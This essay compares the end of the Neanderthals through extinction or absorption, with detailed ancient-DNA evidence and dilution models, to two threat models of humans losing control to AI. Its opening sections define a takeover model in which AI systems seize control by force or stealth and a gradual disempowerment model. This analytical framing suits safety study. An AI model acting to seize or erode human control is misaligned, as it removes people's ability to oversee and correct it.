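# Assimilation and extinction as models of how humans could lose control to AI

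## The two models and the words used to compare them

When a more capable population moves into the range of an older one, the older population may end because the newcomers destroy it or absorb it. Similarly, if AI systems come to outdo humans at most kinds of work and judgement, they could take control by force or deceit, or people could gradually hand control to them through dependence and habit. The Neanderthals are an obvious case to compare with both possibilities, because they vanished within a few thousand years of modern humans' spread into their territory, and many living people carry some of their DNA. Specialists still disagree about how the Neanderthals ended.

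### The Neanderthals and the explanations for their end

Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) were a separate lineage of humans, stockier than people today, with long, low skulls and brains at least as large. They made stone tools, hunted large animals and lived in small groups. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, date their presence in Europe and western Asia to roughly 430,000 to 40,000 years ago. Modern humans had reached Europe from Africa by 45,000 years ago, and Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, estimate that the two overlapped there for at least 5,000 years. A few radiocarbon dates suggest that some Neanderthals survived later. The 2017 explainer *Q&A* mentions dates from Asia as recent as 24,000 years ago, though contamination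 with modern carbon can make old bone look younger than it is.

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) cites estimates that there were only a few thousand Neanderthals, compared with a modern human population ten to a hundred times larger. It groups the proposed causes of their disappearance as demographic, environmental, competitive, or based on interbreeding.

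The Neanderthals may have died out simply because there were so few of them. A small, isolated population can disappear through inbreeding, a shortage of mates, or bad luck in births, deaths and the ratio of boys to girls. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) presents two models in which such effects alone could account for the extinction, without competition from modern humans. The main environmental explanation is climate, since sharp swings in temperature changed the vegetation and therefore the game. Newcomers may also have carried infections to which Neanderthals had no immunity. Competition for food and space would have favoured whichever group hunted better, ate a wider range of food or kept up larger social networks. Most lists of possible causes also include violence between the two groups. Interbreeding could also have absorbed the smaller population into the larger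 over many generations, through the fertile children of mixed couples.

These causes can combine. If a cold spell halves a small population, the survivors have fewer potential mates of their own kind, so they have more reason to mate with the newcomers.

Specialists lean towards demography as the explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate the contribution of each factor from 0 to 6. Small population size averaged 4.44, and no other factor averaged as high as 4. Climate averaged 3.20 and the social advantages of modern humans 3.19, both with a wide spread of answers. For epidemics, 30% of respondents chose "don't know". The survey is a poor guide to how many researchers favour absorption, because the questionnaire did not offer interbreeding as an option, although two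 respondents wrote it in.

The arriving modern humans may not even have been more capable than the Neanderthals. *Neandertal Demise* (2014), a review of the archaeology, concludes that the tools and sites Neanderthals left behind are too similar to those of modern humans for inferiority to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance.

### How DNA records a mixture

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism, a very long sequence of four chemical bases. Humans carry theirs in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. At most positions, everybody has the same base. Where people differ, geneticists speak of gene variants, or alleles. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022) defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the DNA at a given location.

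Introgression is the passing of DNA from one population into another through interbreeding. A child of mixed parentage has to have children with a member of one of the parent populations, and those children have to pass the foreign DNA on in turn. Neanderthal DNA entered modern humans this way and makes up 2–3% of the ancestry of present-day people outside Africa. Genetic dilution is the fall in the share of a population's original gene variants as newcomers keep joining it. If newcomers make up 1% of the parents in every generation, the share of original variants shrinks by 1% of what remains each time, even if nobody dies early.

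Geneticists can also use the length of the introgressed stretches of DNA, or tracts, to estimate how long ago the interbreeding happened. A child with one Neanderthal and one modern human parent has one wholly Neanderthal and one wholly modern chromosome in each pair. When that child's body makes egg or sperm cells, the paired chromosomes exchange pieces, a process called recombination. That child's children therefore inherit chromosomes with long Neanderthal tracts, and the tracts tend to get shorter with each later generation. Geneticists measure tracts in centimorgans. One centimorgan is the distance at which two points on a chromosome have a 1% chance of separating in a single generation, about a million bases on average in humans.

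According to Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021), in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, if all the mixing took place *t* generations ago, tract lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100/*t* centimorgans. The average tract is 10 centimorgans long after ten generations and 1 centimorgan long after a hundred. Some tracts remain uncut for much longer than average, so the longest tracts in a genome provide the most information about recent ancestry.

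Sümer and colleagues used the method on people who died at Ranis, in Germany, about 45,000 years ago. They estimated from the Neanderthal tracts in these people's genomes that interbreeding had happened 56 to 98 generations before they lived, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. Adding this to the radiocarbon age of one of the skeletons dates the interbreeding that left traces in all non-Africans to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

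The clock gives an average date for the mixing but is a much poorer guide to how long it lasted. In simulations with present-day genomes and 10,000 tracts, Iasi and colleagues could distinguish a long period of interbreeding from a single burst only if it had lasted around 1,000 generations. With genomes from people who lived 50 generations after the mixing stopped, 40 to 60 generations was enough. A few very old genomes can therefore reveal more about the duration than thousands of present-day ones.

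### Extinction by hybridisation

Conservation biologists count hybridisation, the interbreeding of genetically distinct populations, among the causes of extinction, so a population can be both "absorbed" and "extinct". *Hybridization and extinction* (Todesco, Pascual and colleagues, 2016) describes two mechanisms. In demographic swamping, the hybrids are sterile or sickly, so every mating with the other population wastes some of the rarer population's reproductive effort. The rarer population's births fall below its deaths, and it disappears along with all its alleles. In genetic swamping, the hybrids are healthy enough to breed and gradually replace unmixed individuals. Eventually no unmixed individuals remain, although their alleles, and sometimes their traits, survive in the mixed population.

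Genetic swamping is by far the more common threat in the literature. Of the 143 cases that Todesco and colleagues collected, 69 involved a risk of extinction, and genetic swamping was the cause in 87% of those. The figure of 69 is not a base rate, because the team searched for papers that contained the word "extinction". Documented losses look rare among mammals. The review *Consequences of Hybridization in Mammals* (2021) found only three papers out of 115 that raised the possibility. One of them reports that the Italian roe deer died out in this way after people introduced the common European roe deer into its range.

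The risk of extinction also depends on the direction in which DNA flows. In the survey by Todesco and colleagues, 67% of the cases in which DNA flowed mainly into the rare species carried a risk of extinction, against 8% of those in which it flowed mainly into the common one. The samples were small, and the difference would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests the team ran. Still, it poses a problem for a simple account in which modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals, because most of the interbreeding that geneticists can detect from the Neanderthals' last few thousand years left Neanderthal DNA in modern humans, the more common group.

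In assimilation, a population stops being a separate group because its members or their descendants join a larger one. In extinction without descendants, a population dies out and leaves no offspring in any other. Some cases fit neither term. For example, a few members of a population can join its neighbours while the rest die childless, and the population's DNA will still turn up in the neighbours' descendants tens of thousands of years later. Neanderthal ancestry in living people shows that some Neanderthals had children whose lines continued among modern humans, but not what became of most Neanderthals.

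### Members, descendants, way of life and control

A population's living members, descendants, way of life, and control over events can each outlast the others. Distinguishing between them clears up much of the confusion about whether a population "survived."

The people of Ranis lost all four. They belonged to the same population as a woman whose skull was found at Zlatý kůň, a site in Czechia about 230 kilometres away. Sümer and colleagues estimate that this population numbered a few hundred, and it left no detectable ancestry in any later group. An earlier study had reported a trace of its ancestry in two genomes from Crimea, but the team could not reproduce the result with better data. The stone tools found at Ranis belong to a tradition that ended about 41,000 years ago. Although the people of Ranis were modern humans, they are a clearer example of extinction without descendants than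 the Neanderthals are.

The Neanderthals and their way of life are gone, but many people today are descended from them in small part.

A population's way of life can also disappear while its descendants survive. The modern humans of 45,000 years ago whose lines continued have billions of descendants, but hardly any of them hunt for a living with stone-tipped weapons. Few people would call that a loss of control, because the changes resulted from what those early humans and their descendants did. Cultural change alone, however deep, is therefore weak evidence that a population has lost control.

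The combination that matters most for AI is one in which a population's members survive and have children but no longer decide what happens to them. The Scottish wildcat is about as close to this as an animal can come. *New Perspectives on European Wildcat (Felis silvestris, Schreber 1777) Habitat Suitability* (2025) gives estimates of between 30 and 430 mature animals, threatened by habitat loss and by disease and interbreeding from feral domestic cats. No unmixed wildcats remain. Those in captive breeding have on average 18% domestic ancestry, and those in the wild have more. Yet a nearly complete wildcat genome survives in pieces scattered across the population, and *How admixed captive breeding populations could be rescued using local ancestry information* (2024) explains how breeders could use DNA markers to restore the cats to nearly what they were before the mixing. This kind of swamping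 is partly reversible, unlike the end of the Ranis population. But conservation bodies, rather than the wildcats, decide whether to reverse it.

Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to shape what happens, whether or not they survive.

### The takeover model and the absorption model

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. In the takeover model, also called conquest, AI systems deliberately seize control against human will. They might do so openly or by stealth, and the people who lose control might die or survive.

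In the absorption model, humans lose influence through dependence, merger and cultural change, without a seizure of power. People pass work and decisions to AI because it handles them better or more cheaply, and eventually they can no longer do without it or overrule it. Merger means that humans and AI join so closely, through implants, copied minds or shared institutions, that they can no longer be counted separately.

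The best-known thesis of this second kind is gradual disempowerment, from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. *Position* argues that step-by-step replacement of human labour and thought could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and contrasts this with the "abrupt takeover scenarios" common in AI safety. People exert some of that influence explicitly, when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions that need human participation often stay in line with human preferences as a result.

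The two models differ over how control passes from humans to AI, so counting survivors would not distinguish them. A takeover could leave every human alive, while absorption could end, after some generations, with no separate human population. Ancient genomes provide evidence about a population's members and descendants, but little about who was directing events as the Neanderthals dwindled. For humans and AI, the most important evidence is a warning sign, an observable change that comes before loss of control is irreversible.

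## What ancient DNA shows about the end of the Neanderthals

### The case for absorption

People outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, which is the plainest evidence for absorption. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share varies between 1% and 4% from person to person and may have been as high as 6–10% in the first few generations after the mixing. Natural selection then removed many slightly harmful Neanderthal variants within 10 to 20 generations, and the level has changed little since.

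Complete absorption of the Neanderthals could produce the 2% Neanderthal ancestry that geneticists observe, because the percentage depends on the relative sizes of the two populations. If modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals ten to one and every Neanderthal joined them, the combined population would have about 9% Neanderthal ancestry. At a hundred to one, it would have about 1%. A limited number of matings early in the spread of modern humans could also produce the observed 2%, if the children's descendants multiplied across Eurasia while most Neanderthals died without mixing.

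The timing gives some support to early, limited mixing. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) catalogued Neanderthal segments in more than 300 genomes from the past 50,000 years. They attribute the vast majority of the gene flow to a single extended period, 50,500 to 43,500 years ago, shared by all populations with Neanderthal ancestry. Neanderthals survived for about 3,000 years after that period, but any later contribution is too small to distinguish in the genomes of living people.

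The geneticist Joshua Akey and his group at Princeton looked for DNA that had moved the other way, from modern humans into Neanderthals. Li, Comi and colleagues published the group's results in *Science* in 2024 as *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*. The group's software, IBDmix, finds stretches of a living person's genome that match a Neanderthal's. It found such stretches even in Africans, whose ancestors had little contact with Neanderthals. A match can come from DNA passing in either direction, so the group needed a way to tell which. Modern humans were more genetically diverse than Neanderthals, so a piece of their DNA in a Neanderthal should create a spot where the Neanderthal's two chromosome copies differ unusually often. The stretches that matched in Africans tended to lie in such spots, while those that matched in non-Africans did not. Li and colleagues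 concluded that DNA from modern humans made up 2.5% of the genome of a Neanderthal from Vindija cave in Croatia and 3.7% of one from the Altai mountains in Siberia.

This also lowered the estimate of how many Neanderthals there were. Geneticists infer a population's effective size, roughly the number of individuals who breed, from its genetic diversity, and some of the Neanderthals' diversity came from modern humans. Fuller-Wright's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans* reports that the estimate fell from about 3,400 breeding individuals to about 2,400. The paper's own summary gives a reduction of about 20%, less than those two numbers imply.

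Akey told Fuller-Wright that he avoids the word "extinction" because "I think Neanderthals were largely absorbed". He thinks their numbers slowly shrank until modern human communities took in the last survivors. The anthropologist Fred Smith proposed this assimilation model in 1989, and Akey considers the new results strong genetic support for it.

The support is weaker than Akey suggests, because the modern human DNA in these genomes is so old. Li and colleagues found two periods in which modern humans passed DNA to Neanderthals, which Fuller-Wright dates to 200,000–250,000 and 100,000–120,000 years ago. The Altai Neanderthal with 3.7% modern human DNA lived about 120,000 years ago, some 80,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared. Other teams have also found this early ancestry. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* dates the mixing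 to about 200,000 years ago. The children of those early encounters stayed with the Neanderthals, so in those cases Neanderthals absorbed modern humans. The new work still supports Akey's case by showing that the Neanderthal population was smaller, but a small population is vulnerable to every cause of extinction.

### Late Neanderthals without modern human ancestors

To study the end of the Neanderthals, geneticists need DNA from those who lived after modern humans reached Europe. In June 2026, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues published genetic data from 27 such Neanderthals, who lived at ten sites in Belgium and France less than about 52,500 years ago. In most of the samples, less than 1% of the DNA was human, and the rest came mainly from microbes. In a thigh bone from the Goyet caves in Belgium, 37% was human, and the team read each position in that genome about 22 times on average. It is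 only the fifth Neanderthal genome of such quality, and it belonged to a woman, GN1, who lived about 45,000 years ago.

For the poorer bones, the team used molecular probes to capture DNA at about 2.3 million positions where archaic humans are known to vary. Contamination from excavators or museum curators would look exactly like modern human ancestry, and in the worst sample it made up 90% of the human DNA. The team therefore kept only fragments with the chemical damage typical of very old DNA.

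The search for modern human ancestors relied on tract length. These Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the first possible meetings with modern humans. After 500 generations, the average tract is 0.2 centimorgans long, but about one in 150 is still longer than 1 centimorgan. A genome with a few per cent of modern human ancestry of that age would contain hundreds of tracts, so several should be longer than 1 centimorgan, and later mixing would leave many more. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues searched ten individuals and found candidate tracts in four, the longest measuring 0.41 centimorgans. None contained the variants that consistently separate modern humans from Neanderthals. The candidates may be remnants of the much older mixing, or stretches both populations inherited from their common ancestors. The search could miss a very small contribution from the earliest meetings, but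 it would detect a modern human great-great-grandparent.

Geneticists have DNA from the cell nucleus of 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and have found no recent modern human ancestor for any of them. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with genomes older than 40,000 years have Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back.

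The contrast between 13 out of 13 and 0 out of 16 is weaker than it looks. Modern humans had mixed with Neanderthals before most of these 13 people lived, and they inherited DNA from that mixing, so the 13 do not represent 13 separate events. A fairer comparison is between the four modern humans who had a recent Neanderthal ancestor and the 16 Neanderthals, none of whom had a recent modern human ancestor. If such ancestors had been equally common in both groups, all four cases would have been modern humans about 3% of the time by chance. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the four come from only two sites, Peştera cu Oase in Romania and Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria.

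The new sample also comes from only one corner of the Neanderthals' range. Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, but radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that the two groups never overlapped in Belgium. If no modern humans lived nearby, the absence of mixed children is unsurprising. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is also slightly more similar to the Vindija genome than to GN1's, which suggests that most interbreeding took place elsewhere. A woman from Arcy-sur-Cure in France, who lived about 42,000 years ago, is a more informative case, because the layer that held her remains also contained a bone that specialists attribute to a modern human. Researchers have found no recent modern human ancestry in her either.

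The genetic dilution model predicts that the last Neanderthals would have carried more and more modern human DNA if modern humans had kept moving into their groups. The groups sampled so far do not show this increase. But if Neanderthals left to join modern humans, the groups they left behind would have stayed unmixed until they vanished. Akey's account, in which modern human communities took in the last survivors, is therefore compatible with the count of 0 out of 16.

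His account has a different problem. The four modern humans from Oase and Bacho Kiro who had recent Neanderthal ancestors are the best evidence that late Neanderthals in Europe had children who grew up among modern humans. But their populations contributed little to anyone alive today, so although assimilation did happen in these cases, most of the resulting lines died out.

### Why the gene flow looks one-sided

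Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from when and where the mixing happened. Modern humans were still few and early in their expansion when they met Neanderthals, and later modern human populations descended from the mixed group. Neanderthals were by then spread across Eurasia, so any modern human DNA probably entered only a few local groups, which geneticists may never have sampled. This explanation requires no difference in behaviour between the two populations. It accounts well for the ancestry that all 13 early modern humans share, but less well for the four whose Neanderthal ancestors lived only a few generations before them.

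Unequal population sizes might also explain the difference, but only if they affected which group people ended up in, for example if a shrinking Neanderthal band was more likely to break up and join a larger group. Otherwise, they would have had the opposite effect. If equal numbers of mixed children had grown up on both sides, they would have made up a larger share of the smaller population, and modern human DNA should be easier to find in Neanderthals than the reverse.

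Perhaps children of mixed parentage grew up mainly with modern humans. A child's DNA enters the population in which that child later finds a mate, so where these children grew up could produce the whole asymmetry even if mating itself was symmetrical. Carles Lalueza-Fox, a palaeogeneticist in Barcelona who did not take part in the research, favours an explanation of this kind. He suggests in Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* (2026) that early modern humans accepted these children but Neanderthals, for whatever reason, did not. There is no direct evidence for this, and it would be hard to find any.

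Hybrids may also have been less healthy or less fertile. Live Science mentions a 2025 hypothesis that differences in a gene involved in red blood cell function caused hybrid women to miscarry. *The Divergence of Neandertal and Modern Human Y Chromosomes* notes that nobody has found a Neanderthal Y chromosome in a modern human, and raises genetic incompatibility as a possible cause, although a rare Y chromosome can also disappear by chance. But poor fertility in hybrids would reduce gene flow in both directions, so it can explain why there was so little mixing but not why the DNA went one way.

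The barrier between the two populations seems to have been strong. Tsoupas and colleagues simulated Neanderthals, hunter-gatherers and later farmers across Europe and its surroundings. They looked for settings that reproduced the Neanderthal ancestry of 715 ancient Europeans, which rises slightly from the southeast of the continent to the northwest. In the simulations that fitted best, fewer than 0.8% of contacts between Neanderthals and modern humans led to fertile offspring. For contacts between hunter-gatherers and farmers, who were all modern humans, the estimate was around 5%, with a very wide margin of error.

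The model leaves out the early removal of Neanderthal DNA by natural selection, so it probably underestimates how often the two groups interbred. It also cannot distinguish people who avoided one another from couples whose children died or were sterile. It is not independent evidence about the cause of the extinction either, because it was built so that the simulated Neanderthals disappear through competition.

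Mate choice is the explanation with the most new evidence. *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased* (2026) reports that modern human ancestry in Neanderthals is 62% higher on the X chromosome than on the other chromosomes. Living people, by contrast, have almost no Neanderthal DNA on the X. The geneticists Alexander Platt and Daniel Harris, who led the work in Sarah Tishkoff's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, infer that the interbreeding was mostly between Neanderthal men and modern human women.

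Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so two thirds of a population's X chromosomes are in women, compared with half of its other chromosomes. If all the modern humans who joined Neanderthal groups were women, the Neanderthals would end up with a third more modern human ancestry on the X than elsewhere. The observed excess is almost twice that, so a single influx of women is not enough to explain it. A mating preference that persisted among the mixed descendants could raise the excess further. Platt told Penn Today, the university's news site, that mating preferences were the simplest explanation. Different migration patterns among men and women could also explain it, but only if they changed in complicated ways over time and between places.

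According to Penn Today, the team also believes it has ruled out incompatible genes as the reason Neanderthal DNA is missing from modern human X chromosomes. Incompatibility should have removed modern human DNA from Neanderthal X chromosomes too, but it is abundant there.

The evidence comes from only three Neanderthals, and most of their modern human DNA dates from long before the two populations last met. The bias also cannot have been total. *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* notes that the Y chromosomes of Neanderthals and modern humans separated too recently for the main split between the populations. Neanderthals must therefore have acquired theirs later from males of the modern human lineage, since only fathers pass it on. Ignacio Martín Lerma, a prehistorian at the University of Murcia, cautioned to Science Media Centre Spain that the results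 are inferred from population models and do not directly show how anyone behaved.

If the bias did hold in the last period of contact, it would fit the asymmetry well. When a modern human mother stayed with her own group, her children by a Neanderthal father would bring Neanderthal DNA into modern humans but no modern human DNA into Neanderthals. In the earlier encounters, the women or their children must have lived among the Neanderthals. The direction of absorption may therefore have depended on where mothers lived, and it may have changed over time.

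### A collapse in numbers without a decline in health

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also looked for signs that these Neanderthals were deteriorating genetically. When close relatives have children, the children inherit long stretches in which both chromosome copies are identical. Neanderthals from the Altai have many such stretches longer than 10 centimorgans, but GN1 has no excess of them. The team found no first cousins or closer relatives among the different individuals it could compare. Three measures of harmful mutations did not rise significantly from earlier to later Neanderthals. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, as saying, "This population in Belgium and France does not seem to be dying out."

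These results count against inbreeding, one of the mechanisms in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, as a general cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. They don't count against the other dangers of a small population. GN1's genetic diversity was normal for a Neanderthal but far below that of people today.

Three months earlier, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) had reported a collapse among late Neanderthals. The study added ten new mitochondrial DNA sequences to 49 from earlier work. Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell nucleus, and children inherit it only from their mothers. Of the 22 late Neanderthals in the comparison, from Spain to the Caucasus, 20 belonged to a single maternal lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Earlier European Neanderthals had belonged to several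 lineages.

The distribution of archaeological sites is consistent with this. Sites were concentrated in what is now southern France during a cold period between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, and afterwards they spread out again across western Eurasia. Fotiadou and colleagues conclude that a small group survived the cold in southern France and that its descendants replaced most other Neanderthals in Europe. They also estimate from the pattern of branching that the effective population fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago.

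A crash of that kind could happen without leaving the genetic signs that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for. A population with *N* breeding members loses about 1/(2*N*) of its diversity by chance in each generation. The decline from 44,500 to 42,000 years ago lasted about 86 generations. Over that time, a population with 1,000 breeding members would lose only about 4% of its diversity, and even one with 100 would lose about 35%. GN1 also lived too early to show the full effect. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues date her to about 45,000 years ago, before the crash began, and Fotiadou and colleagues cite a radiocarbon date of 42,000 to 43,000 years ago.

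The two teams disagree about the longer term. Fotiadou and colleagues find that diversity fell between the earlier and later Neanderthals, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues do not. This is partly because mitochondrial DNA is inherited from one parent and behaves as a single gene. Its effective population size is about a quarter of that for ordinary chromosomes, so it loses diversity faster.

Mitochondrial DNA has also misled geneticists before. As *A question of scale* recounts, it had suggested that Neanderthals and modern humans never interbred, until the first Neanderthal nuclear genome in 2010 showed that they had. In the new Belgian data, the Y chromosomes of late Neanderthals belong to branches that separated about 118,000 years ago, and they do not group by region. Several male lines therefore survived the supposed replacement. A tooth from Couvin, in Belgium, belonged to another late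 Neanderthal from outside the dominant maternal lineage.

The finding of no decline also has a weakness, because all the older high-quality Neanderthal genomes come from the Altai, at the eastern edge of the range, where groups were small and isolated. Western Neanderthals could have lost much of their diversity and still appear no less diverse than the Altai groups. Fotiadou and colleagues say that more nuclear genomes are needed to determine how complete the replacement was.

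Neither result shows where the people went. The number of Neanderthal mothers would fall in the same way whether women died childless or left to join modern humans. If many had left, though, some of their mitochondrial DNA might be expected in living people, but nobody has found any. It could have been lost by chance, but its absence fits better with interbreeding through Neanderthal fathers than with a large movement of Neanderthal women.

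### The butchered remains at Goyet

GN1's leg bones are among 101 Neanderthal remains from the Troisième caverne at Goyet, which date from between about 41,000 and 45,000 years ago. Nearly a third of the remains bear marks of human handling. *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2025) describes cut marks from stripping flesh and separating joints, and bones broken open for marrow. Some fragments had been used to sharpen stone edges. Horse and reindeer bones at the site were treated the same way.

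The remains come from at least six individuals: four women or adolescent girls, a child and a newborn boy. The newborn's bone has no cut marks. The women were short, averaging about 152 centimetres compared with 163 for a group that included men, and their bones were slender. They were not close relatives, and the sulphur in their bones, which reflects the geology of the place their food came from, indicates that they grew up elsewhere.

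To test whether this could be due to chance, Cosnefroy and colleagues drew six individuals at random, 10,000 times, from several model populations. They obtained four females and two juveniles in only 0.1% to 1.8% of draws. Any exact combination is fairly unlikely, however. The mix of people at Chagyrskaya, an Altai site with no suspicion of selection, came up in about 2% to 9% of draws in the same test. The Goyet group is still unusual, and the researchers conclude that somebody chose weaker members of one or more outside groups as victims. They suggest that conflict between groups was the cause.

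Cosnefroy and colleagues do not know who cannibalised the Neanderthals at Goyet, but they think other Neanderthals are more likely than modern humans. Their main reason is that sharpening tools made of human bone have been found at several older sites where only Neanderthals could have made them, and at none of the later sites where modern humans practised cannibalism. They do not rule out modern humans, who were living at Ranis, about 600 kilometres to the east, at roughly the same time. Goyet has also yielded faint traces of the kind of stone tools that the Ranis people made.

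Excavators dug out most of the bones in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and left no usable field records, so it is uncertain whether the remains come from one episode or several. Cut marks cannot establish how the six people died, so the case that they were killed rests on their sex, age and foreign origin. Even if modern humans killed them, six deaths at one cave would be weak evidence about the fate of Neanderthals across a continent. If the killers were Neanderthals, Goyet is evidence of conflict within a population that was about to disappear.

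### What genomes leave open

Genomes show who had surviving children with whom, but very little about why. A Neanderthal man's DNA in a modern human community could have come from a marriage, an alliance between bands, or a rape, all of which would leave tracts of Neanderthal DNA of the same length. DNA evidence also underestimates how many Neanderthals lived among modern humans, because those who had no children there would leave no genetic trace in the community.

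Culture is equally hard to read from DNA. The Neanderthals of Goyet and those of Spy, another Belgian cave, were close genetic relatives, but somebody butchered the dead at Goyet, while the skeletons at Spy may have come from deliberate burials. Fotiadou and colleagues note the same mismatch across Europe, where late Neanderthals were genetically very similar but made a wide variety of tools. Genomes would not show whether Neanderthals adopted the habits of modern human neighbours or taught those neighbours their own.

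The largest gap in the evidence is in places where nobody has recovered good DNA. DNA survives best in the cold, so work on the Iberian and Italian peninsulas is harder, Alba Bossoms Mesa told Live Science. The five high-quality genomes come from Belgium, Croatia and the Altai. The Vindija genome is the closest known match to the Neanderthals who contributed DNA to living people, but geneticists have not yet sequenced a member of that population and do not know what happened to the rest of it.

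## Mathematical models of absorption without killing

Mathematical models offer another way to study the end of the Neanderthals where DNA is missing. Researchers assume a cause and calculate whether it would have been enough to make the Neanderthals disappear in the time available. In several models, the Neanderthals disappear even though neither population is superior and neither tries to destroy the other. Similar equations describe how people give up a language, a kind of absorption that is much better documented.

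### Genetic dilution in a tribe of constant size

Amadei and colleagues imagine a Neanderthal tribe with a constant number of breeding adults. Occasionally, a few modern humans join the tribe and take the places of an equal number of residents. Each group of newcomers makes up a share χ of the breeding adults, and its genes have time to spread through the tribe by ordinary mating before the next group arrives.

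If a gene has one variant that only Neanderthals have and another that only modern humans have, every copy in the tribe is Neanderthal at first. Each cycle of immigration reduces the Neanderthal share by a fraction χ of its current value, so after *j* cycles the share is (1 − χ)ʲ. If people choose mates regardless of origin, the proportion of people with two modern human copies is then [1 − (1 − χ)ʲ]².

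In the paper's main example, χ is 2/30, or two newcomers among thirty breeding adults. With one cycle every 150 years, the tribe changes as follows.

| Cycles | Years | Neanderthal share of gene copies | People with two Neanderthal copies | People with one of each | People with two modern human copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1,500 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
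| 20 | 3,000 | 25% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 33 | 4,950 | 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 77 | 11,550 | 0.5% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The Neanderthal share halves in about 10 cycles. After about 77 cycles, or roughly 11,500 years, 99% of people have the modern human variant of any given gene. About one person in ten would still have a Neanderthal variant in at least one of ten independent genes, and almost everybody would have one somewhere among thousands of genes. The tribe's genetic make-up changes by just over 1% per generation, and the number of people never falls, so a head count would not reveal the change.

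The constant head count is an assumption of the model, and it implies a slow demographic loss even if nobody is killed. If the newcomers had joined without displacing anyone, the thirty breeding adults would have become 184 after 77 cycles, and about 16% of the gene copies would still be Neanderthal. In the tribe of constant size, the number of Neanderthal copies falls from 60 to an average of 0.3, so the Neanderthals' lines must be falling short of replacing themselves by about 1% per generation. Amadei and colleagues do not specify what becomes of the displaced residents, who might move away, die early or have fewer children.

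The result also depends heavily on three other assumptions: neither population's genes confer any advantage, the supply of unmixed modern humans never runs out, and people in the tribe mate freely regardless of ancestry.

The endless supply is the least troubling of these. Over 77 cycles, a group of thirty takes in 154 newcomers, about five times its own size. A modern human population ten to a hundred times larger than the Neanderthals could have provided that many over 11,500 years.

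Amadei and colleagues defend the assumption of no advantage as conservative, arguing that natural selection would only have sped up the replacement. That is true if selection favoured the newcomers' variants. But Neanderthals had long lived in cold climates, and some of their variants may have suited local conditions better. If a local variant has an advantage larger than the rate of immigration, here a little over 1% per generation, selection can keep it in the population indefinitely. Poor fertility in hybrids would also slow the spread of the newcomers' genes.

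Population geneticists have long used this formula for an island that receives settlers from a large continent, as Amadei and colleagues acknowledge. They add to it by following a whole set of tribes and calculating how much chance could change the result. With ten tribes of 100 breeding adults each, the final figure of 99% would vary only between about 98.4% and 99.6%.

### Testing the dilution model against genomes

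The first difficulty is the time available. The team assumes 10,000 to 30,000 years of contact, including early meetings in the Levant, but Sümer and colleagues put the overlap in Europe at at least 5,000 years. After 5,000 years, a tenth of the gene copies in the example would still be Neanderthal. To reach the 99% mark by then, newcomers would have to make up about 15% of the breeding adults in each 150-year cycle, or the cycles would have to come more often. Both are possible, so the length of the overlap does not rule out the model.

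The 2% Neanderthal DNA in living people doesn't test the model either. Amadei and colleagues point out that the mixture would stop changing when immigration stopped, which could explain why a small Neanderthal share has lasted. But the size of that share depends on when immigration stopped. In the example, 2% remains after 57 cycles and 0.5% after 77, so the model could fit almost any percentage if the stopping point were chosen to match.

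The model predicts that modern human ancestry grew in late Neanderthals, which is a much better test. In the example, a tribe would have 37% modern human ancestry a thousand years after the first newcomers arrived. Even if the conversion took 30,000 years, the tribe would have 16% by then. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues could have detected far less than that, but found no recent modern human ancestry.

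Amadei and colleagues anticipated this problem, since the Neanderthal from Vindija already had less modern human DNA than the much older one from the Altai. They reply that mixing was uneven because geography or custom kept some groups apart. On their account, most tribes would have been genetically largely modern human by about 40,000 years ago, and the remains that geneticists identify as Neanderthal would come from the few communities that had stayed isolated.

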